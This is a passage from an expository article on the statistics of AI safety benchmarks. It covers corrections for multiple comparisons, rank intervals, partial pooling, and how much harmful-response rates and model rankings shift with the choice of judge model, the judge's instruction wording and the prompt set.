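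The result that lost significance after correction, with an original p-value of 0.046, was a negative control, a set of one-step arithmetic problems on which the score should be near zero. A positive score there would suggest that the measure detects something other than hidden reasoning, so the correction helped the study pass its own check. The correction seems fair here because eight of the 16 tests were controls, and without correction, eight independent tests of true zeros have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result. But a stricter threshold makes every control easier to pass, including one whose true score is not near zero. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a nonsignificant result does not show that a control's score is zero.

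They treated robustness checks as separate families of tests. All 24 tests that left out part of the score remained significant after Holm correction. In another check, they recalculated the score from all 63 subsets of its six ingredients. On math problems, correction reduced the share of subsets with a significant result from 84–91% to 65–84%, depending on the model and setup.

Correction can also favor a study's conclusion when the study concludes that something is absent. In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on needs that users imply but don't state. One of their measures, Recovery, covers what a model offers after the user has said the task is finished, and they present it as largely separate from what six standard benchmarks measure. They applied the Holm correction to all 36 correlations among their nine measures, and none of the six between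 Recovery and the standard benchmarks remained significant. But those six correlations average 0.51. Across 16 models, a correlation of that size has a p-value of about 0.04 before correction, so correcting for 36 tests would probably make it non-significant even if it were real. The difference between this average and the average correlation among the standard benchmarks is better evidence for their claim, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.57.

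Grouping by claim is easier to defend, as long as the family includes every test that could have led to the same claim. If a team reports that "the defence works against fraud" but could have reported any of ten categories in the same way, the family has ten tests. It has only one if the team named fraud in advance as its only primary outcome. Preregistering the family fixes its membership before anyone knows which choice would help.

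Benjamini and Yekutieli note that when tests are split into families, controlling the false discovery rate in each family also controls it overall, as long as the families are large and each contains some real effects. This is not true of the family-wise error rate. Ten independent families, each with a 5% family-wise error rate, have about a 40% chance of at least one false positive between them.

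### Shared models, prompts and judges

Comparisons in a grid are rarely independent. If model A happens to do badly on a sample of prompts, it will look worse than B, C and D. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six uncorrected pairwise tests produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 26% for six independent tests. The Bonferroni correction reduced the 19% rate to 4.2%, which is a little stricter than necessary.

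In his comparison of six real models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after Bonferroni or Holm correction. One of those three was borderline, since another defensible analysis gave it a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033.

The positive dependence that Benjamini and Yekutieli require means, roughly, that a high result on a test of a nonexistent difference never makes high results on the other tests less likely. One-sided comparisons of several models with a single baseline typically meet this condition, but comparisons between all pairs of models do not. If model B scores worse than it should by chance, A will look safer compared with B, and B will look less safe compared with C, so the results for "A is safer than B" and "B is safer than C" tend to move in opposite directions. The effect may be small in practice,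 since Benjamini and Yekutieli report that two negatively correlated normal tests exceed the intended error rate only very slightly. An evaluator who wants a proven guarantee for all pairs can use their stricter procedure or Holm's.

A shared judge can also make the same error across a whole family of tests. If it wrongly labels the defended model's vague answers as refusals in all ten categories, the ten small p-values will look like ten pieces of evidence. None of the four procedures can detect this, because they all assume that each p-value is valid.

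Arawjo measured how badly unadjusted judge scores can violate that assumption. In a deliberately harsh setup, he compared groups of human-rated responses with no real difference in quality, using a different language-model judge for each group. Depending on the statistical test, 57% to 97% of comparisons were significant at the 5% level. When he used human labels on a random subset to estimate and remove the judges' bias, the rate fell to between 4% and 6%.

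In simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of a false positive peaked when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small bias towards one group is easy to detect when the judge's ratings have little random noise. The evaluator therefore needs to adjust for the judge's bias before correcting for the number of tests.

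### How the procedures perform on small samples

Arawjo also compared correction methods to choose defaults for evalstats, his Python package for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations compared 3 to 20 models or prompts on 15 to 1,000 shared items. He recorded how often each method gave at least one false positive, and its power, meaning how often it found the truly best model or prompt significantly different from every other. The table shows the results for pass-fail scores, including power on small samples from real benchmarks.

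| Method | Any false positive | Power, simulated data | Power, real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 13.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 15.1% |
| Romano-Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| Westfall-Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 14.4% |
| Friedman-Nemenyi | 0.0% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 15.3% |

Shaffer's method improves on Holm's by using the logical relations between comparisons. If A and B differ, C cannot equal both, so fewer of the remaining pairs can be equal and the threshold can rise faster. Romano-Wolf resamples the items to estimate the correlation between test results and take advantage of it. Westfall-Young does this by shuffling scores, but it was much slower and its false-positive rate reached 6.9% at 50 items. The 2.5% figure for Benjamini-Hochberg comes from cases with no real differences, where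 the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The method does not limit the family-wise rate when some differences are real.

Arawjo recommends Shaffer for fewer than 30 items and Romano-Wolf for 30 or more. On real benchmark samples of only ten items, Romano-Wolf gave a false positive 7.8% of the time. He makes an exception for lopsided data, where Shaffer is safer if any condition has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. Safety evaluations will often fall under this exception, because a model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts gives only about four harmful responses in 400.

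The family-wise methods differ in power by at most about three percentage points, except for Friedman-Nemenyi, an older method that does poorly on pass-fail data. All of them miss the best condition most of the time. Collecting more prompts matters much more than which method is used.

For confidence intervals, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which gives each of m intervals an error rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). With ten comparisons, this makes each interval about 43% wider. In the earlier example of 400 prompts, the paired interval of 0.8 to 5.2 points would widen to −0.1 to 6.1 if it were one of ten.

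### The case against correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers should not correct for multiple comparisons. Correction guards against the possibility that chance explains everything in the data, which he considered a poor starting assumption for empirical science. He also objected that reducing false positives always means missing more real effects, and he thought it better to follow some false leads than to overlook an important one.

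His first objection doesn't apply to the four procedures above, whose guarantees hold whichever of the differences are real. The second is serious, and Benjamini and Hochberg give an example. A trial with 421 heart-attack patients compared two clot-dissolving treatments on 15 outcomes, and the p-value for deaths was 0.0095. The Bonferroni threshold was 0.0033, so the lower death rate was not significant. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, its p-value ranked fourth and the threshold was 0.013, so it was significant, but only because three other results, on allergic reactions and bleeding, had even smaller p-values. It is debatable whether fewer allergic reactions should make a lower death rate easier to believe.

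In safety testing, a missed hazard can do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose an evaluator tests ten categories for signs that a new model is worse, with 400 prompts per model in each. In one category the harmful-response rate has risen from 5% to 10%, and the other nine are unchanged. A one-sided test at the 5% level has about an 85% chance of detecting the change. A Bonferroni correction for the ten tests lowers this chance to about 55%.

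On average, the Bonferroni correction prevents 0.4 false alarms (nine categories, each with a chance of one that is 4.5 percentage points lower) but adds 0.3 missed hazards. It is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least three quarters as bad as a missed hazard. If a false alarm leads to a day of extra testing and a missed hazard reaches users, the evaluator should not use the correction here. A developer who uses it makes the new model look safer, because it hides signs of deterioration.

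This argument does not apply to claims of success. If a developer announces that a defence works in six categories and three of these are false positives, people may rely on protection that does not exist. An evaluator can correct claims of improvement for multiple comparisons, leave the threshold for signs of harm at 5%, and check every alarm on fresh prompts. She should decide this before seeing the results. Partial pooling, which estimates all the cells together and pulls noisy estimates towards the average, is an alternative to correction for both improvements and harms.

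False alarms are also a minor problem only when there are few of them. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied automated searches for patterns in a model's behavior, such as a tendency to write overly long summaries of famous novels. Existing methods that use language models to propose and report patterns had false discovery rates of 40% to 95%. At 95%, only about one in 20 reported patterns would be real.

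Their remedy was to spend half of the queries searching for patterns and the other half testing them, with a correction that holds under any dependence between the tests. The correction uses e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when no real effect exists, like the payout from a fair one-dollar bet. To keep the expected share of false patterns among those declared to at most q, the evaluator ranks the m tested patterns by e-value and declares the top k, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(k × q). If she declares R patterns, each false one has an e-value of at least m/(R × q), so its share of the list, 1/R, is at most q/m times its e-value. Since that e-value averages at most 1, each false pattern adds at most q/m to the expected false share. There are at most m false patterns, so the total is at most q.

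The correction brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average for the same number of queries. That is a substantial loss, but the correction is probably worthwhile when most of the leads found without it are false.

The false discovery rate also does not measure how many hazards a search missed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline for finding unintended changes in a model's behavior. The pipeline controls the false discovery rate, but the paper warns that it may miss rare failures because it evaluates typical responses.

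### Tests that nobody reported

Readers can check a correction only if they know how many tests the evaluators ran. Singh and colleagues state that their corrections cover only the tests they report, and the same is true of any published correction.

Suppose a team runs 100 independent tests of a useless defence, publishes the ten with the smallest p-values and applies a Bonferroni correction for only ten tests. The threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005, and the chance that at least one of the 100 p-values falls below it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. The published results would look properly corrected, but their family-wise error rate would be almost eight times the stated 5%.

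Alternative analyses also add to the number of tests. If the team with ten categories had tried three judges and two harm thresholds and reported the combination that looked best, it would have run 60 tests. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0008, and even the first category, at p = 0.001, would not be significant. Dividing by 60 is too strict because the six analyses reuse the same responses, but a reader who sees only one of them cannot work out a better divisor. No count can include the tests that the team would have run if the data had looked different.

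Automated searches increase the number of comparisons but make it easier to record. Madras and colleagues first tried a correction that requires the evaluator to set a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If the evaluator sets it at 100 but tests only 20, the evidence threshold is five times as high as necessary. Their new method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested, including hypotheses tested and then abandoned. In return, the search must use only coarse bands of evidence to choose what to test next, and must stop testing a hypothesis once the evidence or the number of tests reaches a fixed limit.

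## Ranking models and naming the best and worst

Evaluators usually sort a safety table by score, and many readers look only at the top and bottom rows. A ranking of ten models implies 45 pairwise claims. If each of the nine neighbouring pairs independently had a 90% chance of being in the right order, the whole ranking would be right only 39% of the time (0.9⁹). Calling Model A the safest takes only nine comparisons, but the evaluator chose A for this claim because it had the best score.

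### How selection exaggerates the extremes

Suppose ten models all have a true harmful-response rate of 10%, and an evaluator tests each on its own sample of 400 prompts. The standard error of each score is 1.5 percentage points. Among ten independent draws from a bell curve, the lowest is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean and the highest is equally far above it. The best score will therefore average about 10 − 1.54 × 1.5 = 7.7% and the worst about 12.3%, a gap of 4.6 points between equally safe models.

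If the evaluator had named two of these models in advance, a gap of 4.2 points between them would have been significant at the 5% level. But the gap between the best and worst of ten equal models exceeds 4.2 points about 63% of the time. On new prompts, the top-ranked model would again have an expected score of 10% and a one in ten chance of coming first.

Testing all ten models on the same prompts narrows the gap between the best and worst. If their results were as strongly correlated as those of A and B in the earlier example with 400 shared prompts, the average gap would be about 2.2 points. But paired tests also detect smaller differences, so the best and worst would still differ significantly about as often.

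Selection also exaggerates real differences. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as the noise, then on average half of the best-scoring model's apparent advantage over the average model is due to chance. With ten models, the best score will average 6.7%, while the true rate of the model with that score will average 8.4%.

Small samples are more likely to produce extreme scores. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, point out that large estimates are a by-product of large standard errors. A category with 25 prompts and a true harm rate of 10% has a 7% chance of scoring 0% and a 10% chance of scoring 20% or more. With 400 prompts, either result would be practically impossible. In a table that ranks categories of different sizes, the smallest will tend to appear at the top and bottom.

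One remedy is to split the prompts at random, use one half to pick the best and worst models, and estimate their rates from the other half. The new estimates have no selection bias, although their standard errors are about 40% larger than those from the full set.

### Giving each model a range of ranks

A rank interval shows which positions in the ranking are compatible with the data. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build it from pairwise tests. With rank 1 as the safest of M models, the interval for a model runs

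from 1 + (number of models significantly safer than it)
to M − (number of models significantly less safe than it).

In the example below, the evaluator tests five models on separate samples of 400 prompts. She tests each of the ten pairs in both directions and applies Holm's correction to all 20 tests.

| Model | Harmful responses | Significantly safer models | Significantly less safe models | Rank interval |
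| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 (2%) | None | C, D, E | 1 to 2 |
| B | 12 (3%) | None | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| C | 28 (7%) | A | E | 2 to 4 |
| D | 32 (8%) | A, B | E | 3 to 4 |
| E | 60 (15%) | A, B, C, D | None | 5 |

The evaluator can name E as the worst model, but she can say only that the safest is A or B. She also can't sort the models into distinct tiers, because B is significantly safer than D, but C doesn't differ significantly from either.

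Because the correction covers all 20 tests, she can be 95% confident that all five intervals are right at once. Neuhof and Benjamini mostly use a weaker guarantee, which applies to one model at a time. Holm's correction then covers only that model's four comparisons in each direction, at 2.5% per direction. This would narrow B's interval to 1 to 2 and C's to 3 to 4. However, Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the weaker guarantee does not cover a model selected after ranking. An evaluator who reports the interval for whichever model came first needs the guarantee that covers all five intervals at once.

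Tukey's test, which accounts for picking the largest gap among several averages, can also produce simultaneous intervals. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) sorts the items and, for each one, counts how many items above and below it the test fails to separate from it. For the ten equal models above, Tukey's test would require a gap of about 6.7 points to separate two models, well above the 4.6 points that chance produces on average between the best and worst.

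### Reporting ties

If three models truly tie for first place, ranks 1, 2 and 3 all describe each of them equally well. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (2017) therefore gives each tied item the whole range, so a valid interval for any of the three models must contain all three ranks. The paper notes that one could instead assign the middle rank.

The bootstrap, a common shortcut, does not reliably meet this requirement. The evaluator resamples the data many times, ranks the models each time and reports the range that covers most of each model's ranks. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when no models tied but only 66% of the time when some did. Intervals based on Holm's correction contained them at least 98% of the time in both cases. The bootstrap probably fails because every resample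 comes from the same data, so a model that came first by luck tends to come first again.

A nonsignificant difference does not show that two models are equal, so it is safer to call such a pair "statistically unresolved", the term used in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), than "tied". In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) suggest counting a model as better only if the data show that it leads by more than a margin, such as 2 points, so that trivial differences do not decide the order.

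They also show that a rank interval depends on what the evaluator treats as a sample. They ranked 15 models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects, using 100 questions per subject and 100 versions of the prompt. Each interval narrowed to a single rank when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but many intervals overlapped when they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider population. In the second analysis, three models could have ranked fourth.

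A claim about safety in general has the same difficulty, because it extends to harm categories that nobody tested. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* gives a method for combining a model's rank intervals from several categories into a prediction for a new one. With seven categories, the prediction runs from the lowest rank in any of the intervals to the highest. If each category's interval has 95% confidence, the prediction is guaranteed to contain the model's rank in an eighth category at least 70% of the time. Raising that guarantee to 95% would take at least 40 categories. Both guarantees assume that old and new categories are random draws from the same population, which is doubtful when experts chose the categories.

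### Ties near zero

Ties are common when most models rarely respond harmfully. If ten models each have a true harmful response rate of 0.5%, each will give an average of two harmful responses in a test of 400 prompts. Each model then has a 13% chance of a perfect score, and the order of the others depends on one or two responses.

*HELM Safety*'s results have this problem on a large scale. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a dataset page from a Stanford lab, compiles results for 81 models on 400 HarmBench requests, or 32,400 responses. If all 81 models were equally safe, about 162 of the 3,240 possible pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level without correction. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.000015. A model would then need at least 17 harmful responses out of 400, or 4.3%, to be significantly less safe than a model with none.

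AIMS marks this benchmark as saturated, which generally means that scores are too close to the limit for the test to still separate the leading models. One of the 81 models received the same label on all 400 requests, so the lab's Rasch analysis has no finite estimate of its score. The analysis gives each model a score θ and each request a difficulty z, and makes the chance of a safe response depend on θ − z. When all of a model's labels are the same, a more extreme θ always fits the data better. The responses therefore place this model at one end of the scale but don't show how far out it is.

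Saturation also depends on how evaluators use the requests. *HELM Safety* sends them directly, whereas the original HarmBench evaluation applies 16 attack methods to them. Testing with attacks may separate models that tie on direct requests.

### Partial pooling

Rank intervals leave the scores unchanged and widen the uncertainty around them, while partial pooling changes the scores. It pulls them towards the average, most strongly in the cells with the least data.

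Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe a version for pass-fail scores called a beta-binomial hierarchical model. Applied to harm categories, it has three levels:

1. The number of harmful responses in a category follows a binomial distribution, given the number of prompts and the category's true rate.
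2. The model's true rates in different categories come from one beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β.
3. α and β have prior distributions, which describe what the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the data.

If α and β were known, the estimate for a category would be

(harmful responses + α) / (prompts + α + β).

The beta distribution acts like α + β extra prompts, of which α produced harm. In practice, the evaluator estimates α and β from all the categories together. If the categories differ by little more than chance would produce, α + β is large and the pull toward the average is strong. The table uses α = 4 and β = 36, which gives an average rate of 10%.

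| Harmful responses | Raw rate | Pooled estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 25 | 0% | 6.2% |
| 5 of 25 | 20% | 13.8% |
| 0 of 400 | 0% | 0.9% |
| 80 of 400 | 20% | 19.1% |

The small categories move a long way towards 10%, while the large ones barely move.

Gelman and colleagues argue that partial pooling often makes a separate correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary. In their view, two groups are almost never exactly equal, so the errors to worry about are getting the direction of a difference wrong and greatly misjudging its size. Corrections such as Bonferroni's widen intervals without reducing exaggerated estimates. Partial pooling moves the estimates closer together and makes fewer differences significant.

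In the simplest case, where every group has the same standard error s and the true values have a standard deviation of t, pooling multiplies the observed difference between two groups by t²/(t² + s²). It also reduces the uncertainty of the difference, but by less, so the z-score shrinks overall:

pooled z = ordinary z × 1/√(1 + s²/t²).

The z-score falls by 29% if the true values vary as much as the noise, and almost to zero if they hardly vary. Pooling would therefore pull the scores of ten equal models close together. In the earlier example with real differences, it would move the best score from 6.7% to 8.4%, which is the average true rate of the model that scores best. When its assumptions hold, pooling removes the exaggeration that comes from selecting the best score.

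Gelman and colleagues tested pooling in a simulation based on an exam-coaching experiment in eight schools. The true effects varied much less than the noise. Ordinary comparisons found at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right direction. With pooling, these figures were 5% and 89%. When differences are large, pooling can also support more claims than a correction does. For example, it identified more differences between US states' mathematics scores than a correction for the false discovery rate did.

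A pooled analysis can also express a ranking as probabilities. The evaluator draws many plausible sets of true rates from the fitted statistical model and counts how often each AI model ranks first. In the five-model example, A would have about an 80% chance of being the safest and B about 20%, even without pooling. These probabilities are more informative than calling the pair unresolved, but they depend on the prior.

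### What pooling assumes

Pooling treats the true rates as draws from a common distribution. This is reasonable if the evaluator has no reason to expect a particular category to stand out. It can mislead if a developer has trained a model to refuse requests in most categories but neglected one. If the neglected category has 25 prompts and a true rate of 20%, pooling will tend to pull its estimate towards the average and make the weakness look smaller. Publishing the raw counts next to the pooled estimates lets readers see how far pooling has moved each one. The evaluator can also include known differences between categories in the statistical model, so that it pulls each estimate only towards those of similar categories.

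The prior can also determine the conclusion. Longjohn and colleagues give an example with two models and three tasks. Model B answers 115 of 200 questions correctly on the first task, against 100 for model A, and they score equally on the other two, which are much larger. A bootstrap interval for the average difference includes zero, while the hierarchical model gives the correct conclusion that B is better. But its prior is equivalent to about 4,000 earlier questions on which B had scored 52.5% and A 50%. The estimated lead is 1.3 points, and it would still have been 1.2 points if B had answered only 100 questions correctly on the first task, so nearly all of the lead comes from the prior.

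Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present HiBayES, software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting hierarchical models to AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 observations. They say the estimates need no adjustment for multiple comparisons because one model produces them all at once. Users still have to choose priors and check that the fit has converged. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the same software, found that on a benchmark for AI agents, hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole clusters.

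*Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?* (Ogle, Peltier and colleagues, 2019) analysed 201,600 simulated datasets in which some groups were equal and others differed, and found that hierarchical models do not guarantee a family-wise error rate of 5%. When pooling was weak or moderate, even slightly unequal sample sizes could push the rate above 5%.

A few very unsafe models in a safety table could weaken the pooling by increasing the estimated spread of true rates. If the spread is 5 points and the standard error is 1.5, pooling shrinks z-scores by only 4%. Comparisons between the safest models would then get almost no correction, even though those models could be practically equal. For four real datasets, Ogle and colleagues simulated new data to measure the error rates of the statistical models they had fitted. A safety evaluator could do the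 same before deciding that she needs no further correction.

Pooling also accounts only for the comparisons included in the model. If the evaluator chose the judge or the exclusions after seeing the results, pooling doesn't correct for that choice. Gelman wrote in *In one of life's horrible ironies* that he had published a paper on why researchers usually needn't worry about multiple comparisons, but now spent "lots of time" worrying about them, referring to his work on forking paths.

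### Pooling in an international test of AI agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of AI agents by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. One part used HiBayES to study how well two models, E and F, solved cybersecurity challenges. This part measured capability, so a higher score meant a more skilled agent, not a safer one.

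The teams ran the models on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from Intercode, with ten attempts per task. They then varied the sampling temperature, the output limit, the instructions and the available tools. After comparing several statistical models, they chose a beta-binomial one that grouped tasks by benchmark and partially pooled the effects of the two AI models. Adding a level for subject area made the fit slightly worse.

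The choice of benchmark affected success most, and Cybench was much harder than Intercode. Model E tended to do better than F, but their 95% intervals overlapped slightly. Of the settings the teams varied, only temperature had a significant effect, and higher values reduced E's success rate.

In a separate analysis of average scores in the same report, E's success rate on Intercode fell from 67.5% with the standard instructions to about 62% with either of two alternatives, and Seah and colleagues conclude that structured instructions reduce performance. The hierarchical analysis, however, found no significant effect of changing the instructions. That result suggests caution about differences seen for a single model on a single benchmark, although it does not prove that instructions have no effect.

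The comparison of E and F has two weaknesses. With only two models, the data provide very little information about how much models vary, so the strength of the pooling between them depends heavily on the prior. The test environment may also have worked less reliably for F. On Intercode, a keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. The tasks were often still solvable, but the faults may have lowered F's score, and a statistical model of the scores cannot separate the effect of faults from a lack of skill.

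### Removing a few data points

Another way to test a ranking is to find how little data must be removed to change it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that measures user preference rather than safety. Users see two models' answers to a prompt and vote for the better one.

Chatbot Arena gives each model a score θ such that model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^(θj − θi)). Huang and colleagues tested whether removing some votes would change the ranking. With 57,477 votes, there are too many possible subsets to try them all, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. Any change they report is real, but the method can miss others.

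Removing two votes, or 0.0035% of the total, changed which model came first. Both leading models were versions of GPT-4, and in each removed vote one of them had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, says in MIT News' *Study* that some influential votes may have come from users who mis-clicked or weren't paying attention. The ranking on MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, was much more stable. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

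The procedure looks for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so it does not estimate how often the ranking would change by chance. Any very close contest will fail this test. In their slides for the study, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it.

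When the models in a safety table share the same prompts, the evaluator can often do the calculation by hand. In the earlier example, A failed 40 of 400 prompts and B failed 52, including 16 that A passed. Removing 13 of those 16 prompts, or 3.3% of the total, would put B ahead. On a saturated benchmark of 400 prompts, one model might give one harmful response and another three, all to different prompts. Removing the three prompts that the second model failed (0.75%) would then reverse their order.

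A lead can pass this test without being statistically significant. If one model gives no harmful responses and another gives five, removing prompts can make them tie but can't reverse their order, yet the exact paired p-value is 0.06. A few prompts in the smallest category may also decide the ranking when a score averages seven categories equally, because one prompt in a category of 25 then counts as much as 16 prompts in a category of 400.

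The test is most useful for finding the responses that determine the ranking. An evaluator can read three responses in a few minutes and correct any labels the judge got wrong before announcing a winner.

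## Testing whether the judge or the benchmark changes the ranking

To find out whether another judge or another set of prompts would change the ranking, an evaluator has to repeat the comparison with each alternative. Dropping a few responses only shows whether the ranking depends on a handful of data points.

### Scoring the same responses with every judge

The evaluator saves one set of responses and has every judge label all of them. Statisticians call this a crossed design because every model is paired with every judge. Since the responses are the same, any difference in scores between judges must come from the judging. If each judge scored new responses, part of the difference would be due to chance in what the models wrote.

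In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that direct robots choose a safe response to a hazard, such as a knife whose blade points at the person about to take it. GPT-5 judged the responses, and the researchers then rescored five models' responses with two other judges. The table shows the percentage of safe decisions on tasks with a single image, with the change from the score GPT-5 gave in brackets.

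| Model | Judge: GPT-5 | Judge: Claude Sonnet 5 | Judge: Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 | 54.9 (−1.2) | 55.5 (−0.6) |
| EmbodiSafety-4B | 52.2 | 51.0 (−1.2) | 51.4 (−0.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5 | 50.5 (−1.0) | 53.0 (+1.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.3 | 49.1 (−1.2) | 51.6 (+1.3) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3 | 36.4 (−0.9) | 38.1 (+0.8) |

With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, every model scores about one point lower than with GPT-5, so the order stays the same. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, two models score lower and three score higher, and the three models in the middle change places. Changing the judge can change the ranking only if it shifts some models' scores more than others, which statisticians call an interaction between model and judge.

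To measure these effects, the evaluator splits each score into parts:

score = overall average + model effect + judge effect + interaction.

The variance of each part is called a variance component, and its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to read. For the table above, the standard deviations are 7.0 points for models, 0.7 for judges and 0.6 for the interaction. Differences between models are more than ten times as large as the typical effect of a judge on those differences. The judge figures are rough because there are only three judges. The model figure includes some luck because every judge scored the same responses, so a model that did well by chance did so under all of them.

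### Twelve wordings of one judge's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept the judge model fixed and changed only its instructions. Six models responded once to each of 400 HarmBench requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, labelled every response under 12 versions of the instructions.

All 12 versions defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behavior. Half told the judge to check the response claim by claim, and the other half asked for one overall verdict. Half also gave the judge a persona, such as a senior safety evaluator. Each of the four combinations had three wordings meant to be equivalent.

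DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version of the judge's instructions. Most of that range came from differences between supposedly equivalent wordings. In the claim-by-claim version with a persona, DeepSeek V3 scored 13.3% when the instructions called the judge an expert in AI safety assessment and 33.3% when they called it a seasoned content safety specialist. The deliberate changes, adding a persona or asking for an overall verdict, moved the average rate by at most about 3 points, whereas a change of wording moved a model's rate by up to 10.8 points on average.

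The order of the models was much steadier than their rates. Zhang compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The mean over all pairs of wordings was 0.89. Six models form 15 pairs, so on average fewer than one pair changed order between two wordings.

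In Zhang's published rates, the standard deviation is 8.8 points for models, 4.0 for wordings and 3.6 for the interaction between the two. Much of this interaction only widens the gaps between models without changing their order, although an interaction of the same size could reorder many of them. For example, a wording that makes the judge flag more responses can add 24 points to DeepSeek V3's rate and only 2 to GPT-4.1's, but DeepSeek V3 ranks last with or without those added points.

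Some pairs in the middle did change places. Zhang resampled the requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two wordings put a pair of models in opposite orders. This happened in 83.6% of resamples for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 67.9% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 55.8% for GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5. These figures sound worse than they are, because one dissenting wording out of 12 is enough to count as a reversal. In the actual data, Kimi K2.5 had a lower rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under 11 of the 12 wordings, and under the other it was only 0.6 points higher. (The figures for GLM-5 need checking. The main results give a swing of 18.6 points for this model and an appendix gives 6.4.)

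DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every wording, so its position is stable, as Zhang says. Zhang also describes the other end of the ranking as stable, but MiniMax M2's position there is less secure. Although it always had the lowest rate or tied for it, it swapped places with GPT-4.1 in 51.5% of the resamples.

The effect of wording also differed between harm categories. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points, perhaps because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the benchmark, so this variation alone can move the overall rate by about 10 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, and copyright may account for most of that range. Evaluators making claims about dangerous assistance could get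 a steadier score by reporting copyright separately.

Harassment had a swing of zero because the judge found no harmful responses to any of the 25 harassment requests under any wording. Cybercrime is better evidence of robustness, because the judge labelled 15% of those responses harmful on average and the rate swung by only 3.5 points across wordings.

Zhang also tried three judge models. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of responses, against 7.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.6% for MiniMax M2. But GLM-5 used only the third wording of each set, and those wordings also produced the highest rates when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge. Separating the effect of the judge from that of the wording would require running each judge with all 12 wordings.

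### Exchanging prompts and scorers between benchmarks

A benchmark combines a set of prompts with a scorer, made up of a judge model, its instructions and a threshold for harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell paired every scorer from five benchmarks with every set of prompts, which gave 25 combinations. The 13 open models they tested answered each prompt once, and all five scorers labelled the same answers.

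Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that a model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points when they changed only the scorer, and 9.9 points when they changed only the prompts. The evidence that scorers matter more is borderline, and they call the comparison suggestive. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and the one-sided p-value was 0.05, which would be about 0.10 in a two-sided test.

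Both standard deviations include differences in general strictness, which do not affect the models' order. The researchers therefore also compared the models' ranks, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it flags nearly everything. Gemma-2-9B-IT was always among the three safest models, and two models deliberately modified to stop refusing requests were always among the four least safe.

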